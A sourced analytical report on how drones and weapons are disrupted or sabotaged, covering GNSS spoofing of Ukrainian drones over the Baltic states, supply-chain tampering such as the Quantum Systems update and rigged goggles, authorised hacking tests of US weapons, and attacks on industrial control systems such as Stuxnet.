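There is good evidence that Russia broadcasts false satellite signals in the region. According to C4ISRNET (2026), Lithuania counted 36 spoofing transmitters with a reach of 450 kilometres in late May, up from three at the start of 2025. Researchers from Gdynia Maritime University and the University of Colorado traced interference to two coastal sites in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, each next to a known electronic warfare unit. The dispute is over whether Russia aims the drones at its neighbours, which it denies.

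Several ministers say Russia is deliberately sending Ukrainian drones off course. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said that Russia was "directing these drones into NATO territory", according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is “directing” Ukrainian drones into NATO territory, Estonian foreign minister says* (2026). His Lithuanian colleague Kęstutis Budrys used the word "deliberately". Ukraine's foreign minister said on May 10 that investigations had proved deliberate diversion in the Latvian case, and a ministry spokesman later cited intelligence without giving details. Yet on May 27 a Ukrainian military source told Reuters that an investigation into how Russia was making the drones veer was still under way. Ukraine could know that the diversion was deliberate before knowing how it was done, but the word "proved" looks premature.

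The armed forces have been more careful than the ministers. Latvia's military has said that electronic warfare "can" alter a drone's path, which would also be true of plain jamming.

Marek Kohv, a security analyst in Estonia who has seen some of the wreckage, doubts that Russia steers the drones. He thinks it mainly jams the satellite signal, and that taking control would be more complicated and possible only for a very short time. He also notes that some of the drones that entered Estonia came down in random places. *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, likewise calls claims of systematic takeover "likely exaggerated" and says navigation errors are the more plausible cause in most cases.

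Some drones would have strayed without any interference, because of weather, manufacturing defects or accumulated sensor error. Public reports of stray drones are also biased, because a Ukrainian drone that drifts west crashes in a country with a free press, while one that drifts east may fall in an empty part of Russia and never make the news. According to BB.LV's account of the BBC analysis, this bias could make it look as if drones were being pushed towards NATO even if they were straying evenly in all directions.

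The crashes in Lithuania are harder to explain as ordinary drift. Lithuania borders Russia only at Kaliningrad, which Ukraine had not attacked by the time of the BBC analysis, and the March crash site is about 350 kilometres from Russia's Pskov region. Errors that large suggest spoofing, unless the drones' planned routes ran much further west than Ukraine has acknowledged. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine deliberately flew drones along the Baltic border because Russia would not want to fire into NATO territory. Ukraine denies this. If the source is right, the route would explain why small errors so often took drones into Latvia or Estonia, but Russia would still be responsible for any errors it caused.

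Little evidence supports Russia's claim that the Baltic states opened their airspace to Ukrainian attacks. DFRLab's *Russian narratives about Baltic drone incursions miss Europe, land in Global South* (2026) describes how the claim spread from a Kremlin-linked Telegram channel, which posted a map of supposed flight paths on March 26, to state television and then to senior officials. After the Rēzekne strike, pro-Kremlin channels invented a collision with a passenger train and five deaths. Euronews' *Russia plotting 'false flag' using Ukrainian drones, Lithuania warns* (2026) reports on fears in August that Russia itself might stage an attack. The BBC analysis had already dismissed the idea that Russia could relaunch captured drones unnoticed, because serial numbers on the parts would reveal what it had done.

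### Two drones at one depot

The Rēzekne strike looks least like chance, because two drones hit the same oil depot. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian military's centre for autonomous systems, suggested that the drones might have been searching for targets with onboard image recognition and mistaken Latvian oil tanks for similar ones in Russia. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States* considers the same possibility. On this account, the strike required both an enemy's interference, which brought the drones to the wrong country, and the drones' own targeting software, which then picked out something to hit there.

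But Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, had told Schifrin and Kopelev of the American broadcaster PBS that the two drones investigators had examined were not of the type that chooses its own targets. She said further details were classified. Her statement deserves more weight than Kairišs's because it is based on an examination of the wreckage rather than an inference from where the drones fell, though outsiders cannot check it.

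A third explanation is that the two drones had the same programmed target and the same navigation error, so they came down close together and hit the oil tanks by chance. It requires neither onboard recognition nor a Russian decision to hit Latvia. The drones' programmed coordinates would help to test this explanation, since the depot should be the same distance and direction from both sets of coordinates.

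Russia's intent matters less in law than the ministers' language suggests. Just Security argues that Russia violated Baltic sovereignty if its interference caused the crossings, whatever it intended. Intent matters more in deciding whether Russia unlawfully used force, because force "against" a state implies a purpose, though wilful disregard of a known risk might be enough. Wilful disregard seems closest to the public facts, because after March Russia knew where some of the drones were ending up, and the interference continued.

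### Russian drones pushed towards NATO

Ukraine also interferes with satellite navigation, and Russian drones too end up in the wrong country. The September 15 drone entered Lithuania from Belarus after midnight and crashed near Kaunas. *Italian NATO jet downs drone in Lithuania* (Sytas and Laizans, 2026) reports that it carried an explosive and that the Lithuanian defence minister wanted the debris examined before saying whether it was a Russian provocation. A Ukrainian military source thought the debris in photographs came from a Geran-2, the Russian-built version of the Shahed, according to Lrytas' *Ukrainos šaltinis* (2026).

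The next day Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, said that the drone was most likely a Russian one bound for Ukraine and diverted by Ukrainian electronic warfare. The Moscow Times' *Drone Downed in Lithuania Was Russian and Likely Aimed at Ukraine* (2026) gives no technical evidence for this, but Nausėda is an ally of Ukraine and had no obvious reason to blame its defences for an armed drone over his own country. He did not suggest that Ukraine had aimed the drone at Lithuania, though his foreign minister accuses Russia of deliberately diverting drones by the same means.

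The journalist David Axe makes a stronger claim about a large attack on Odesa in December 2025 in *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025). From videos shot in and around the city, he concluded that Ukrainian transmitters were making Shaheds' navigation systems overestimate their altitude, so that the drones descended and landed gently on the ground or the water. Humphreys's team produced this effect in New Mexico, so the explanation is plausible. However, a video can show a soft landing but not the altitude the drone had calculated, and a fault might cause the same landing. Ukraine's air force said it had shot down or "suppressed" 417 of the 466 drones in that attack, but it gave no separate figure for spoofing. Even if Axe is right about the videos, "taking control" in his title is an overstatement, since Ukraine would have sent the drones no commands.

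### How precisely an attacker can choose the new course

Making a drone miss is much easier than making it hit something else. A false position shifts the drone relative to its planned route, so an attacker who doesn't know the route can't predict where it will end up. The same false position would send a drone bound for Ust-Luga and one bound for Primorsk to different places. The attacker would also have to keep the drone within reach of the false signals and hope that its motion sensors didn't reveal that the signals were false.

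A country defending an oil port doesn't need such precision, because any large enough error protects the port. The defenders may not care much where the drone comes down. Most of the Baltic drones up to late May crashed in open fields or flew out again, which is roughly what careless defence would produce. That pattern doesn't rule out deliberate steering in a few cases, or a general preference for pushing drones west.

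Iran's claim to have chosen where an RQ-170 landed remains the best-known claim of its kind, but Iran has never shown how it was done. In the Baltic case, the evidence that an attacker chose the landing place would be stronger if several drones with different programmed targets had all come down at one place, and their logs showed that each had calculated a normal flight. The Baltic investigators may have some of those logs. Latvia has classified what it found in two of the drones, and has withheld even the model of the one shot down in August to avoid harming Ukraine's operations.

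## Sabotage through suppliers, software updates and captured equipment

Jamming and spoofing work only while a weapon is within range of a transmitter. Months before launch, a saboteur can tamper with the weapon's parts, software or maintenance computers, and needs no contact with it in flight. Suppliers also send the same part or program to many customers, so one alteration can produce a common-cause failure across a whole fleet. Most of the cases again involve piloted drones, some of them unarmed, but autonomous weapons get their parts and programs the same way.

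### A false update from a German manufacturer

In late October 2026 the German drone maker Quantum Systems detected intruders in its networks. Militarnyi's *Cyberattack on Quantum Systems* (2026), citing the magazine Der Spiegel, reports that the intruders had placed malicious code on the company's internal update server. They disguised it as an update to Qbase, the program soldiers use to plan flights of the Vector reconnaissance drone. Ukraine and the German armed forces both fly the Vector. The false update spread to servers of the German armed forces and other customers, where an inspection found it, but it did not reach the drones.

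The Bundeswehr grounded all its Quantum Systems drones as a precaution. The company said the fleet was ready to fly again by November 13, according to WinFuture's *Cyberangriff auf Quantum Systems* (2026). Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. dpa-AFX's *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Drohnenfirma Quantum* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Bamberg are investigating unknown suspects.

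The company has acknowledged the attack, and German security agencies have joined the investigation, but the code's intended effect is not public. The code disabled nothing directly. The drones stayed on the ground because their owner no longer trusted them. Vignard had predicted such groundings, and this one happened even though no malicious code has been reported in the grounded drones.

### Servers for Russian drone software

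DJI, a Chinese company, makes civilian drones that both Russia and Ukraine use in combat. Its firmware, the software built into the drone, limits how high and where they can fly. A Russian volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front wrote a replacement, "1001", that removes these limits. The group does not publish it, to keep it from civilians and Ukrainians. According to Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, service centres install it from special laptops, which apparently receive new versions from the group's servers. By August 2024 there were more than 400 of these centres.

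In July 2025 attackers broke into those servers, displayed a false message on the laptops and shut the system down. The group publicly acknowledged the attack, which Russian military developers rarely do, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. The group told the centres to disconnect their laptops but called the risk of malicious code in the firmware "extremely low". It then checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes.

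The group had an obvious reason to reassure its users, and it checked only one week. Still, the attackers' behaviour fits the group's account. They announced the break-in on the installers' screens, and anyone who had secretly altered the firmware of thousands of drones would have had good reason to keep it quiet.

Shakirov estimates the military effect from the group's own figures. The group claimed to have converted 100,000 drones by August 2024, 200,000 by March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May. That is roughly 500 to 560 a day, so each day without the laptops could delay about that many drones. Outsiders cannot verify the totals, and Russian units could use other conversion software in the meantime. Nobody had claimed the attack when he wrote, though he thought Ukrainian military intelligence was a reasonable guess.

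Ukrainian military intelligence did claim an earlier attack, in February 2024. According to Kyiv Post, it said that servers that helped drones tell friend from foe had stopped working and that Russian forces had lost access to their drones. Shakirov describes what appears to be the same attack but reports a smaller effect. He says it targeted COS Project, another volunteer group, whose users could not update their drone controllers. He thinks the attackers flooded the servers with traffic, which can block access without a break-in, though they may also have used other means. Some disruption is likely, but the claim that it stopped drones already in service comes only from the Ukrainian side.

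The evidence about an attack on Gaskar, a Russian drone manufacturer, is also one-sided. In July 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence and two hacker groups said they had destroyed terabytes of the company's data and disabled its production software. Gaskar admitted an "attempted attack" but said its facilities had kept working. The Record could not verify the claims (*Ukraine-aligned hackers claim cyberattack on major Russian drone supplier*, 2025). The attackers also said they had copied source code and design documents. If so, the theft may matter for longer than any interruption to production, because source code can help an enemy look for weaknesses in drones already in use.

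### Malware at an American drone base

Keeping a computer off other networks does not always protect it, because people still have to carry data to it. In September 2011 malware appeared on a stand-alone network at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which American pilots flew drones over Afghanistan and other countries. Staff moved information between systems on portable hard drives, and the malware was on those drives.

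Published accounts of a malware infection at a U.S. Air Force drone base conflict. Shachtman (2011) reported in *Get Hacked, Don't Tell* that a virus in the drone "cockpits" was recording pilots' keystrokes, and that officials at the base had known for two weeks without telling the Air Force's network defenders, who learned of it from the press. Two days later, Air Force Space Command stated in *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011) that the network defenders had found the malware themselves and told the base. It also said that the malware stole login details rather than keystrokes and had infected support computers separate from the flight controls.

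Shachtman relied on unnamed insiders, and the Air Force had its reputation to protect, so it is hard to choose between their accounts. They agree that there was no sign of damage to the drone systems or of data leaving the military. The Air Force also called the malware a type "found routinely on computer networks". If so, it probably reached Creech by accident, and perhaps nobody was trying to attack the drones.

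### Rigged goggles, cables and pagers

In January and February 2025, Russian drone units received about 80 sets of video goggles, which show pilots the view from the drone's camera, as gifts from volunteer organisations. Some of the goggles contained explosives. Euromaidan Press (2025) cites a Telegram channel that traced all the shipments to one anonymous donor and counted at least eight injured operators. TWZ's *Explosive-Laden Goggles Sent To Russian FPV Drone Operators* (2025) describes earlier Russian reports that said investigators intervened before any of the goggles went off.

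Unnamed sources in Ukrainian military intelligence said that the agency had bought and rigged the FPV drone goggles and that Russian volunteers had passed them on. Romanenko (2025), *Ukrainian intelligence operation caused explosions in Russian FPV drone goggles*, and the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine behind FPV goggles explosions in Russia, source claims* both report this account, though they may share a source. Reports from both sides describe rigged goggles, but who was hurt, and how badly, remains disputed.

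Khomenko, in *Russian Soldiers Killed by Rigged Fiber-Optic Cables Intended for FPV Drones*, describes a similar report by a Russian Telegram channel that booby-trapped reels of cable for fibre-optic drones had killed at least two soldiers. Keating (2026), in *Crossings in Wartime*, calls the claims about the goggles and reels only partially verified. An unnamed security official told her that both had reached the troops through private aid deliveries, which are faster than official supplies but harder to trace. A unit that switches to cable to avoid jamming depends on suppliers for one more part.

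Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, made a similar trade-off. ASIS International's *Exploding Pager Attack Puts Spotlight on Tampering Along the Supply Chain* explains that its leaders told members to carry pagers instead of mobile phones, which Israel might intercept or track. On September 17, 2024, thousands of those pagers exploded at the same time, killing at least 11 people and injuring more than 2,700, according to the first day's count.

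Israel confirmed its responsibility in November, when the prime minister's office acknowledged that Benjamin Netanyahu had approved the attack (The Times of Israel, *Netanyahu’s office confirms Israel was behind devastating pager attacks on Hezbollah*). The supply route is less clear. The Taiwanese brand Gold Apollo said that a Hungarian partner, BAC Consulting, had produced the pagers (Dawn, 2024).

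The pager operation is the firmest public evidence that a state can tamper with thousands of devices, get an enemy to distribute them, and keep the tampering secret until it chooses to act. Pagers are not weapons, so the attackers had to add explosives, which an armed drone already carries. Some of the pagers went off in supermarkets and on streets, which illustrates how little such an attacker may know about the surroundings of each device.

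### Malicious software in captured drones

Armies often reuse captured drones, which gives the original owner a way to sabotage them. In April 2025, reports appeared of Ukrainian drones carrying malware that targeted anyone who connected them to a computer or flew them after capture. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukraine's Trojan horse drones* lists the claimed effects: damaging the port used to connect the drone to a computer, blocking new firmware, or hijacking the reused drone and revealing its new operator's location.

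The list comes from a Reddit post that accompanied a video, and Forbes interpreted the tactic but did not examine the code. The claim about blocking reuse is more modest and seems plausible. Hijacking would be a takeover, though an unusual one, because Ukraine would be regaining command of a drone it had built. There is no published case of Ukraine doing this to a drone in flight.

### Why governments fear foreign parts

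Whoever writes a drone's firmware can decide much of what the drone will do. The "1001" software, made to remove restrictions that DJI had built in, is good evidence of this because installing it changes how the drone behaves. The claims that foreign suppliers have hidden a way into military drones, and that somebody has used it, remain suspicions.

In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment in the United States, added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to its list of unacceptable security risks. New models on the list cannot get its approval. The security determination attached to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) warns that foreign drones could be "disabled at will via software updates". For this it cites government guidance on what such drones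 could do, but no case in which a supplier had disabled them this way.

The ban was also meant to promote a domestic drone industry, which the determination describes as a national security imperative in itself, and it covered allies as well as China. The commission later exempted certain foreign drones and components after the Department of War found that they posed no unacceptable risk at present, according to the law firm Goodwin Procter.

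The closest thing to a reported takeover comes from India. Firstpost's *Indian Army's 'Make in India' drones hacked in border areas* (2025), citing the magazine India Today, describes two incidents in which hackers supposedly exploited Chinese components. In one, drones in eastern Ladakh, near China, failed to take off. In the other, an unnamed defence official said, a drone on the line that divides Kashmir flew into Pakistani-held territory after "people across the border" took control of it.

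A drone, presumably the same one, did cross that line in August 2024. The Indian Army said at the time that it had lost control through "a technical malfunction" during training, and asked Pakistan to return it, Outlook India reported. According to the official, the army first took the incidents for technical faults and later found hacking. However, UAS Vision's *India Cancels $26M Deal for 400 Drones with Chinese Parts* quotes another unnamed source on the investigation, which seems to have blamed a "technical glitch". The source added that the army had more than 180 of these drones and was generally satisfied with them. Neither side has published a flight log or an analysis of the suspect part. Jamming or false navigation signals could also have sent the drone over the line, even if none of its parts had been compromised.

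India cancelled the order for 400 drones anyway. In August 2026 its army opened a laboratory that inspects drone firmware for hidden passwords and remote-access tools. Inspectors can weigh and test an airframe, but firmware is harder to examine (The Week, 2026). The laboratory also checks whether a drone accepts only updates that its manufacturer has approved. This check is sensible, but it might not catch an attacker who had already broken into the manufacturer, as happened at Quantum Systems.

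Ukraine, which depends heavily on Chinese electronics while fighting a close partner of China, worries more about losing its supply. ABC News' *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal* (2026) calls a Chinese export cut-off the country's "greatest fear". The share of Ukraine's imported drone parts that came directly from China fell from nearly 90% at the start of 2024 to 28% in the first eight months of 2026, though some parts recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely Chinese too. One manufacturer said switching entirely to Western suppliers could raise costs by up to 60%.

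Ukraine has flown huge numbers of drones with Chinese parts, and no takeover through those parts has become public. This is some evidence against widespread hidden access, but not strong evidence, because a supplier with such access might save it for a war of its own, since using it once would warn every other customer.

### Delay, damage and live control

None of these cases is an example of denial, and only the Kashmir drone might be one of redirection. The others involve disabling, some form of interception, or a claimed takeover.

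| Case | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum Systems, 2026 | Disabling, through the owner's decision to ground the drones | Confirmed |
| "1001" firmware, 2025 | Disabling of the installation service; delay to new drones | The developers acknowledged the break-in; the size of the delay is an estimate |
| Servers for drone software, 2024 | Disabling of servers; delay to updates | Some disruption likely; one side claims a wider effect |
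| Gaskar, 2025 | Theft of design data; delay to production | Disputed |
| Creech, 2011 | None established; the malware could steal login details | Infection confirmed; details disputed |
| Goggles and cable reels | Disabling, with injury or death of operators | Partly verified; casualties disputed |
| Hezbollah pagers, 2024 | Disabling by explosion, with deaths and injuries | Confirmed |
| Captured Ukrainian drones, 2025 | Disabling; possible takeover | A video and press analysis |
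| Indian drones, reported in 2025 | Failure to take off; possible takeover | Disputed |

Attackers did not gain live control of a weapon in any confirmed case. The pagers came closest, in that they apparently exploded on a remote signal, but the signal could only detonate them.

Disabling a drone is easier to arrange in advance than steering it. A saboteur at a factory or an update server does not know where or when a particular drone will fly, and steering it would still require a way to send it orders in flight. An explosion or a dead server requires no further contact. The victims' caution adds to the damage, as it did when the Bundeswehr grounded its fleet and the Russian developers told hundreds of centres to unplug their laptops. The public record probably overstates somewhat the share of attacks that disable equipment, since explosions are conspicuous, while hidden access that works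 well may never come to light.

A saboteur also has less need for live control over an autonomous weapon than over a piloted one. If someone alters its target list or search area before launch, the weapon can carry out the altered mission without another order. Tampering with its model's training data could have a similar effect. The intruders at Quantum Systems got their code into an update for mission-planning software, where such a change could be made. The Vector is a reconnaissance drone, and nothing published indicates that the code could alter a flight plan. With the same kind of access to an armed autonomous drone, an intruder might be able to choose who it attacks.

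## Break-ins to weapons networks and industrial control systems

The intruders broke into Quantum Systems, a supplier. Breaking into a weapon's own network could give an attacker more, perhaps including the ability to command the weapon. Most public evidence that this is possible comes from people the weapon's owner asked to try it.

### Authorised attacks on American weapons

US military teams test new weapons by trying to hack them before soldiers receive them. The fullest public account of the results is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. GAO staff read test reports from 2012 to 2017 on selected weapons and interviewed testers, National Security Agency officials and the managers of nine major weapons programmes. Nearly all the major weapons under development that went through operational testing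 in those years had "mission-critical" weaknesses, which could stop a weapon from doing its job.

A two-person team got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, where it could see what the operators saw and manipulate the system. A third displayed a pop-up message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Most of this required only simple tools. One programme had corrected only one of the 20 weaknesses listed in an earlier assessment by the time the next team arrived.

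Operators often failed to notice the test teams' intrusions. One team worked inside a system for several weeks undetected. Another rebooted a system to imitate an attack, but its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal for it. A third system's alarm software correctly flagged the intruders, but its warning light was always red, so people had stopped paying attention to it. In these tests, ordinary unreliability was enough to hide intrusions, a problem Vignard feared the unexpected behavior of machine learning would cause.

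GAO uses "weapon system" to cover aircraft, ships, vehicles, radios and satellites, and secrecy rules kept it from naming specific systems. The unclassified report gives no case of a team aiming or firing a weapon. Full control of a system's computers may have included that ability in some tests, but readers can't tell from the report.

GAO noted several limits to its findings. Makers could repair a weakness before the weapon entered service, and some programmes did better than others. One weapon kept out remote attackers, though not people who could physically reach it. But the tests were short and fairly mild. One team had only 41 hours with the system, most teams imitated attackers of low to moderate skill, and the tests did not cover counterfeit parts. GAO therefore thought the known weaknesses were probably a small share of the total.

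Other reporting names one system, the Mobile User Objective System, which uses satellites and ground stations to carry secure messages for troops. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation, reported that a Navy team tested it in 2015 and 2016 and found more than 1,000 weaknesses. According to a Pentagon test report, half of them had a high potential of letting an intruder in. General Dynamics, which is responsible for the ground systems, replied in 2018 that it was confident in their security and that the Navy had authorised the system to operate that August. The number of weaknesses is a poor measure of how hard a break-in would be, since one serious flaw can matter more than hundreds of minor ones. Frank Kendall, who ran weapons buying at the Pentagon until 2017, disputed GAO's claim that serious attention to the problem began only around 2014.

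The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) rates 12 systems for survivability, which is roughly whether they can keep working under attack. Six passed, two passed in part and four failed, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems passed, so the share rose from 30% to 50%. This rise could easily be chance. If every system had a 30% chance of passing, six or more out of 12 would still pass about 12% of the time. DOT&E also rates different systems each year.

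The office also sends teams to enter military buildings in person. It ran nine such missions in fiscal 2025 and found that intruders at several sites could go on to attack the computers. A radio receiver can also serve as an entrance to the computers behind it, so the earlier distinction between attacks on the link and attacks on the network does not always hold. DOT&E reported that relatively simple cyberattacks delivered by radio caused critical disruptions to missions during tests in fiscal 2023.

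Outsiders may learn less about these weaknesses in future. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes a GAO finding from June that staff cuts at the test office since May 2025 "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". If the office reports fewer weaknesses in the next few years, that may be because it examined less.

### The US Army's new command network

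A break-in to a single weapon is limited by what that weapon can do, but a command network connects many weapons. The US Army is building one such network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), to link soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril leads work on a prototype, with Palantir and Microsoft among its partners.

On September 5, 2025, an Army technology official, Gabriele Chiulli, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk". According to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), any authorised user could open all applications and data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no record of what users did. The network also ran applications from outside companies that the Army had not checked. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others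 each had more than 200 weaknesses still to assess. Chiulli thought an enemy was likely to gain lasting access without being detected. He also complained of "a rush to get capabilities into the system", in a passage Pomerleau quotes in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That is compatible with the memo, since several of the worst findings concerned other companies' applications. Chiulli's superior, Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of the process of sorting and fixing such problems, and the Army told reporters it had resolved the risks with the developer (Collins, 2025). The two companies and the Army all had an interest in saying these things, but the memo described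 an early prototype, and nothing published from it indicates that an enemy had got in.

By August 2026 the network had more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, some of them for operating drones, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Army officials said they now scan each application's code before admitting it and keep scanning it afterwards. During a recent test, monitoring software detected one application behaving oddly and automatically cut it off while investigators checked whether somebody had compromised it. Axios doesn't report what they found. Some soldiers also lost access to parts of the network because of connection problems, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup.

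The automatic cut-off is an improvement on a system that kept no logs, if it works as the officials described. There is still little independent confirmation that it does. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that after an exercise early this year, Army testers listed a review of the system's vulnerabilities among the tasks for future tests. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032.

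### Attacks on machinery

Industrial control systems are the computers that open valves, switch power lines and regulate motors. A false command to them moves something physical, as it does with weapons. Unlike weapons, they have a public record of successful enemy attacks.

| Case | Effect | Recovery | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–2010 | Roughly 1,000 uranium centrifuges damaged, by outside estimate | Months to replace them; enrichment continued | Iran admitted some damage; American and Israeli role reported but not officially acknowledged |
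| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers without power | Up to six hours; control centres impaired for more than two months | Confirmed; US charged Russian officers |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv without power | About an hour | Confirmed; US charged Russian officers |
| Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017 | Two emergency shutdowns | Uncertain | Confirmed; US charged a Russian researcher |
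| Viasat satellite internet, February 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems unusable | Weeks | Confirmed; US, UK and EU blamed Russia |
| Polish grid, December 2025 | No widespread disruption | Little to restore | UK and EU blamed Russia |
| British power plant, 2026 | One small plant shut down | Four days | Reported; Iranian hackers suspected |
| French supermarkets, 2026 | Refrigeration disrupted at about 700 shops | Unclear | Reported |

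The Stuxnet program spread to the computers of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on portable drives, since the plant was not connected to the internet. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until some of them broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings that the program had recorded earlier. Iranian engineers therefore had good reason to suspect faulty parts. The attackers needed no live connection, because they had written all the program's instructions in advance. Stuxnet is the closest public precedent for sabotaging an autonomous weapon before launch.

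The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid is a well-documented case of attackers taking live control. They used the power companies' own software to disconnect substations, and some operators watched the cursor move across the screen by itself. Power returned within hours because technicians drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand. Technicians can't reach a weapon in flight, so a similar takeover of a drone could be much more serious.

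A year later an automated program did the switching at a substation near Kyiv, causing an outage of about an hour. Dragos, an American industrial security company, later argued that the attackers had also tried to disable protective equipment so that restoring the power would damage the machinery. If so, that part of the attack failed.

The Saudi attack could have done much more harm than it did. The malware had reached the plant's safety controllers, separate computers that shut the plant down if pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. With the controllers disabled, a fault or a second attack could have caused an explosion or a release of toxic gas. Instead, the plant shut down, apparently because of a mistake in the attackers' code. The attackers had targeted the safety controllers, which do roughly for a plant what a kill switch does for a weapon.

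Viasat, an American company, provided satellite internet to customers in Ukraine, including the armed forces. About an hour before the Russian invasion, attackers who had broken into the network's management system sent commands that erased essential data in customers' modems. The satellite was unharmed, but Viasat had to ship nearly 30,000 replacement modems. About 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost remote monitoring but kept turning. The military effect is disputed. Viktor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first spoke of a huge loss of communications but later said that the army had mainly used other lines, with the satellite service as a backup.

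The latest attacks have mostly done less damage. In Poland, the attackers wanted to cut communication between renewable energy equipment and power distributors, and they tried to use a program that destroys data (SC Media, *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB*, 2026). A British power plant, a remotely controlled generator of about 15 megawatts, stayed offline for four days (Zorz, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, 2026). *Никаких взрывов, только смена IP-адресов* (Antipov, 2026) attributes the stoppage to altered network settings rather than physical damage. *UK power facility disabled for days after suspected state-linked cyberattack* (Jones, 2026) places it in a wave of attacks on poorly protected devices in the water and energy sectors. That wave may not be over, since researchers warned this week that an Iran-linked group had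 expanded its abilities (Geller, *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, 2026).

The supermarket case had the widest reach, with refrigeration disrupted at about 700 shops, according to Bosch (2026) in *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers*. Disruption at so many shops in one attack suggests that they shared software or a remote service, which would make this a common-cause failure.

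### Operations against missile networks

On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone over the Gulf region. President Trump called off retaliatory air strikes, but US Cyber Command went ahead with an attack on computers that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used to control rocket and missile launches, the Washington Post reported two days later. Iran's telecommunications minister said that American attacks had not succeeded. In August, US officials told the New York Times that the operation had wiped a database the Guards used to plan attacks on oil tankers, and that Iran was still trying to recover.

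The operation seems well established, since officials described it to several news organisations, but the account of its effect comes only from the American side. Even in that account, nobody took control of an Iranian missile. If the attack disabled Iran's missile forces at all, it did not do so for long, since in January 2020 Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops.

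The evidence on North Korea is weaker. The New York Times reported in 2017 that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on the country's missile programme three years earlier. Many test launches failed afterwards, including seven of eight tests of the Musudan missile in 2016. Several missile experts doubted that the attacks were responsible, because new missiles often fail and North Korea was testing this one in a hurry. Neither government has published anything that shows whether sabotage or bad engineering caused the failures, and it's possible that neither knows.

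### Why testers win control and wartime attackers mostly disrupt

American testers have repeatedly taken control of weapons, whereas attackers in the wartime cases on record have cut communications, erased data or switched systems off. Test conditions may explain part of the difference. Managers of some programmes told GAO that testers received more information about a system, and more access to it, than an enemy would have. Testers and NSA officials replied that this help only makes up for an enemy's larger budget and lack of a deadline.

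The reply is fair where a rich state has chosen one weapon and can work on it for years. It is less convincing for an enemy who must deal with dozens of weapons in the middle of a war. Testers also choose when to attack, while a wartime attacker has to get in early, stay hidden while the owner updates the software, and still have access when it is needed. But the tests can also understate what an attacker could do. According to DOT&E, commanders in large exercises allow only controlled, low-impact effects, because a serious one could ruin the training. So tests give good evidence that outsiders can get in, but much weaker evidence about what an enemy could do with that access during a battle.

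Taking control of a system is also harder than breaking it. An attacker can erase a modem if he knows how to delete its data, but to steer a missile he needs to know how its software represents a target, which checks it performs and what the operator will see. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that attackers of this kind face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, where gaining in one usually means losing in the others. The cases above fit this fairly well. Stuxnet did precise damage but took years to prepare, while the more ambitious attacks on the Kyiv substation and the Saudi plant both went wrong.

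This barrier may be lower for cheap drones than for missiles. An enemy can rarely practise on a stolen missile-control network, but both sides in Ukraine collect hundreds of each other's drones and have time to take them apart. AI that finds flaws in software may lower the barrier further. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* (2026) reports that attackers have used AI-written malware against American energy, water and farming businesses. Neither captured drones nor AI helps an attacker much with keeping access to a system until the day it is needed.

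Secrecy could also explain some of the gap, if states that can take over an enemy's weapons are saving that ability for a major war, or if victims call these takeovers malfunctions. There is evidence outside the military that attackers prepare in advance and wait. GAO (2025) cites an American assessment that hackers sponsored by China have sought positions in US infrastructure networks so that they could disrupt the infrastructure in a crisis.

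Secrecy probably isn't the main reason, though. If Russia had been saving an ability to take over Ukrainian weapons, the first morning of its full-scale invasion would have been a good time to use it. The known attack from that morning, on Viasat, disrupted communications. Russia may have tried something else and failed, or succeeded without anyone publishing it. But after almost five years of fighting, with many people on both sides examining captured equipment, frequent hijacking of weapons through their networks would be hard to keep secret.

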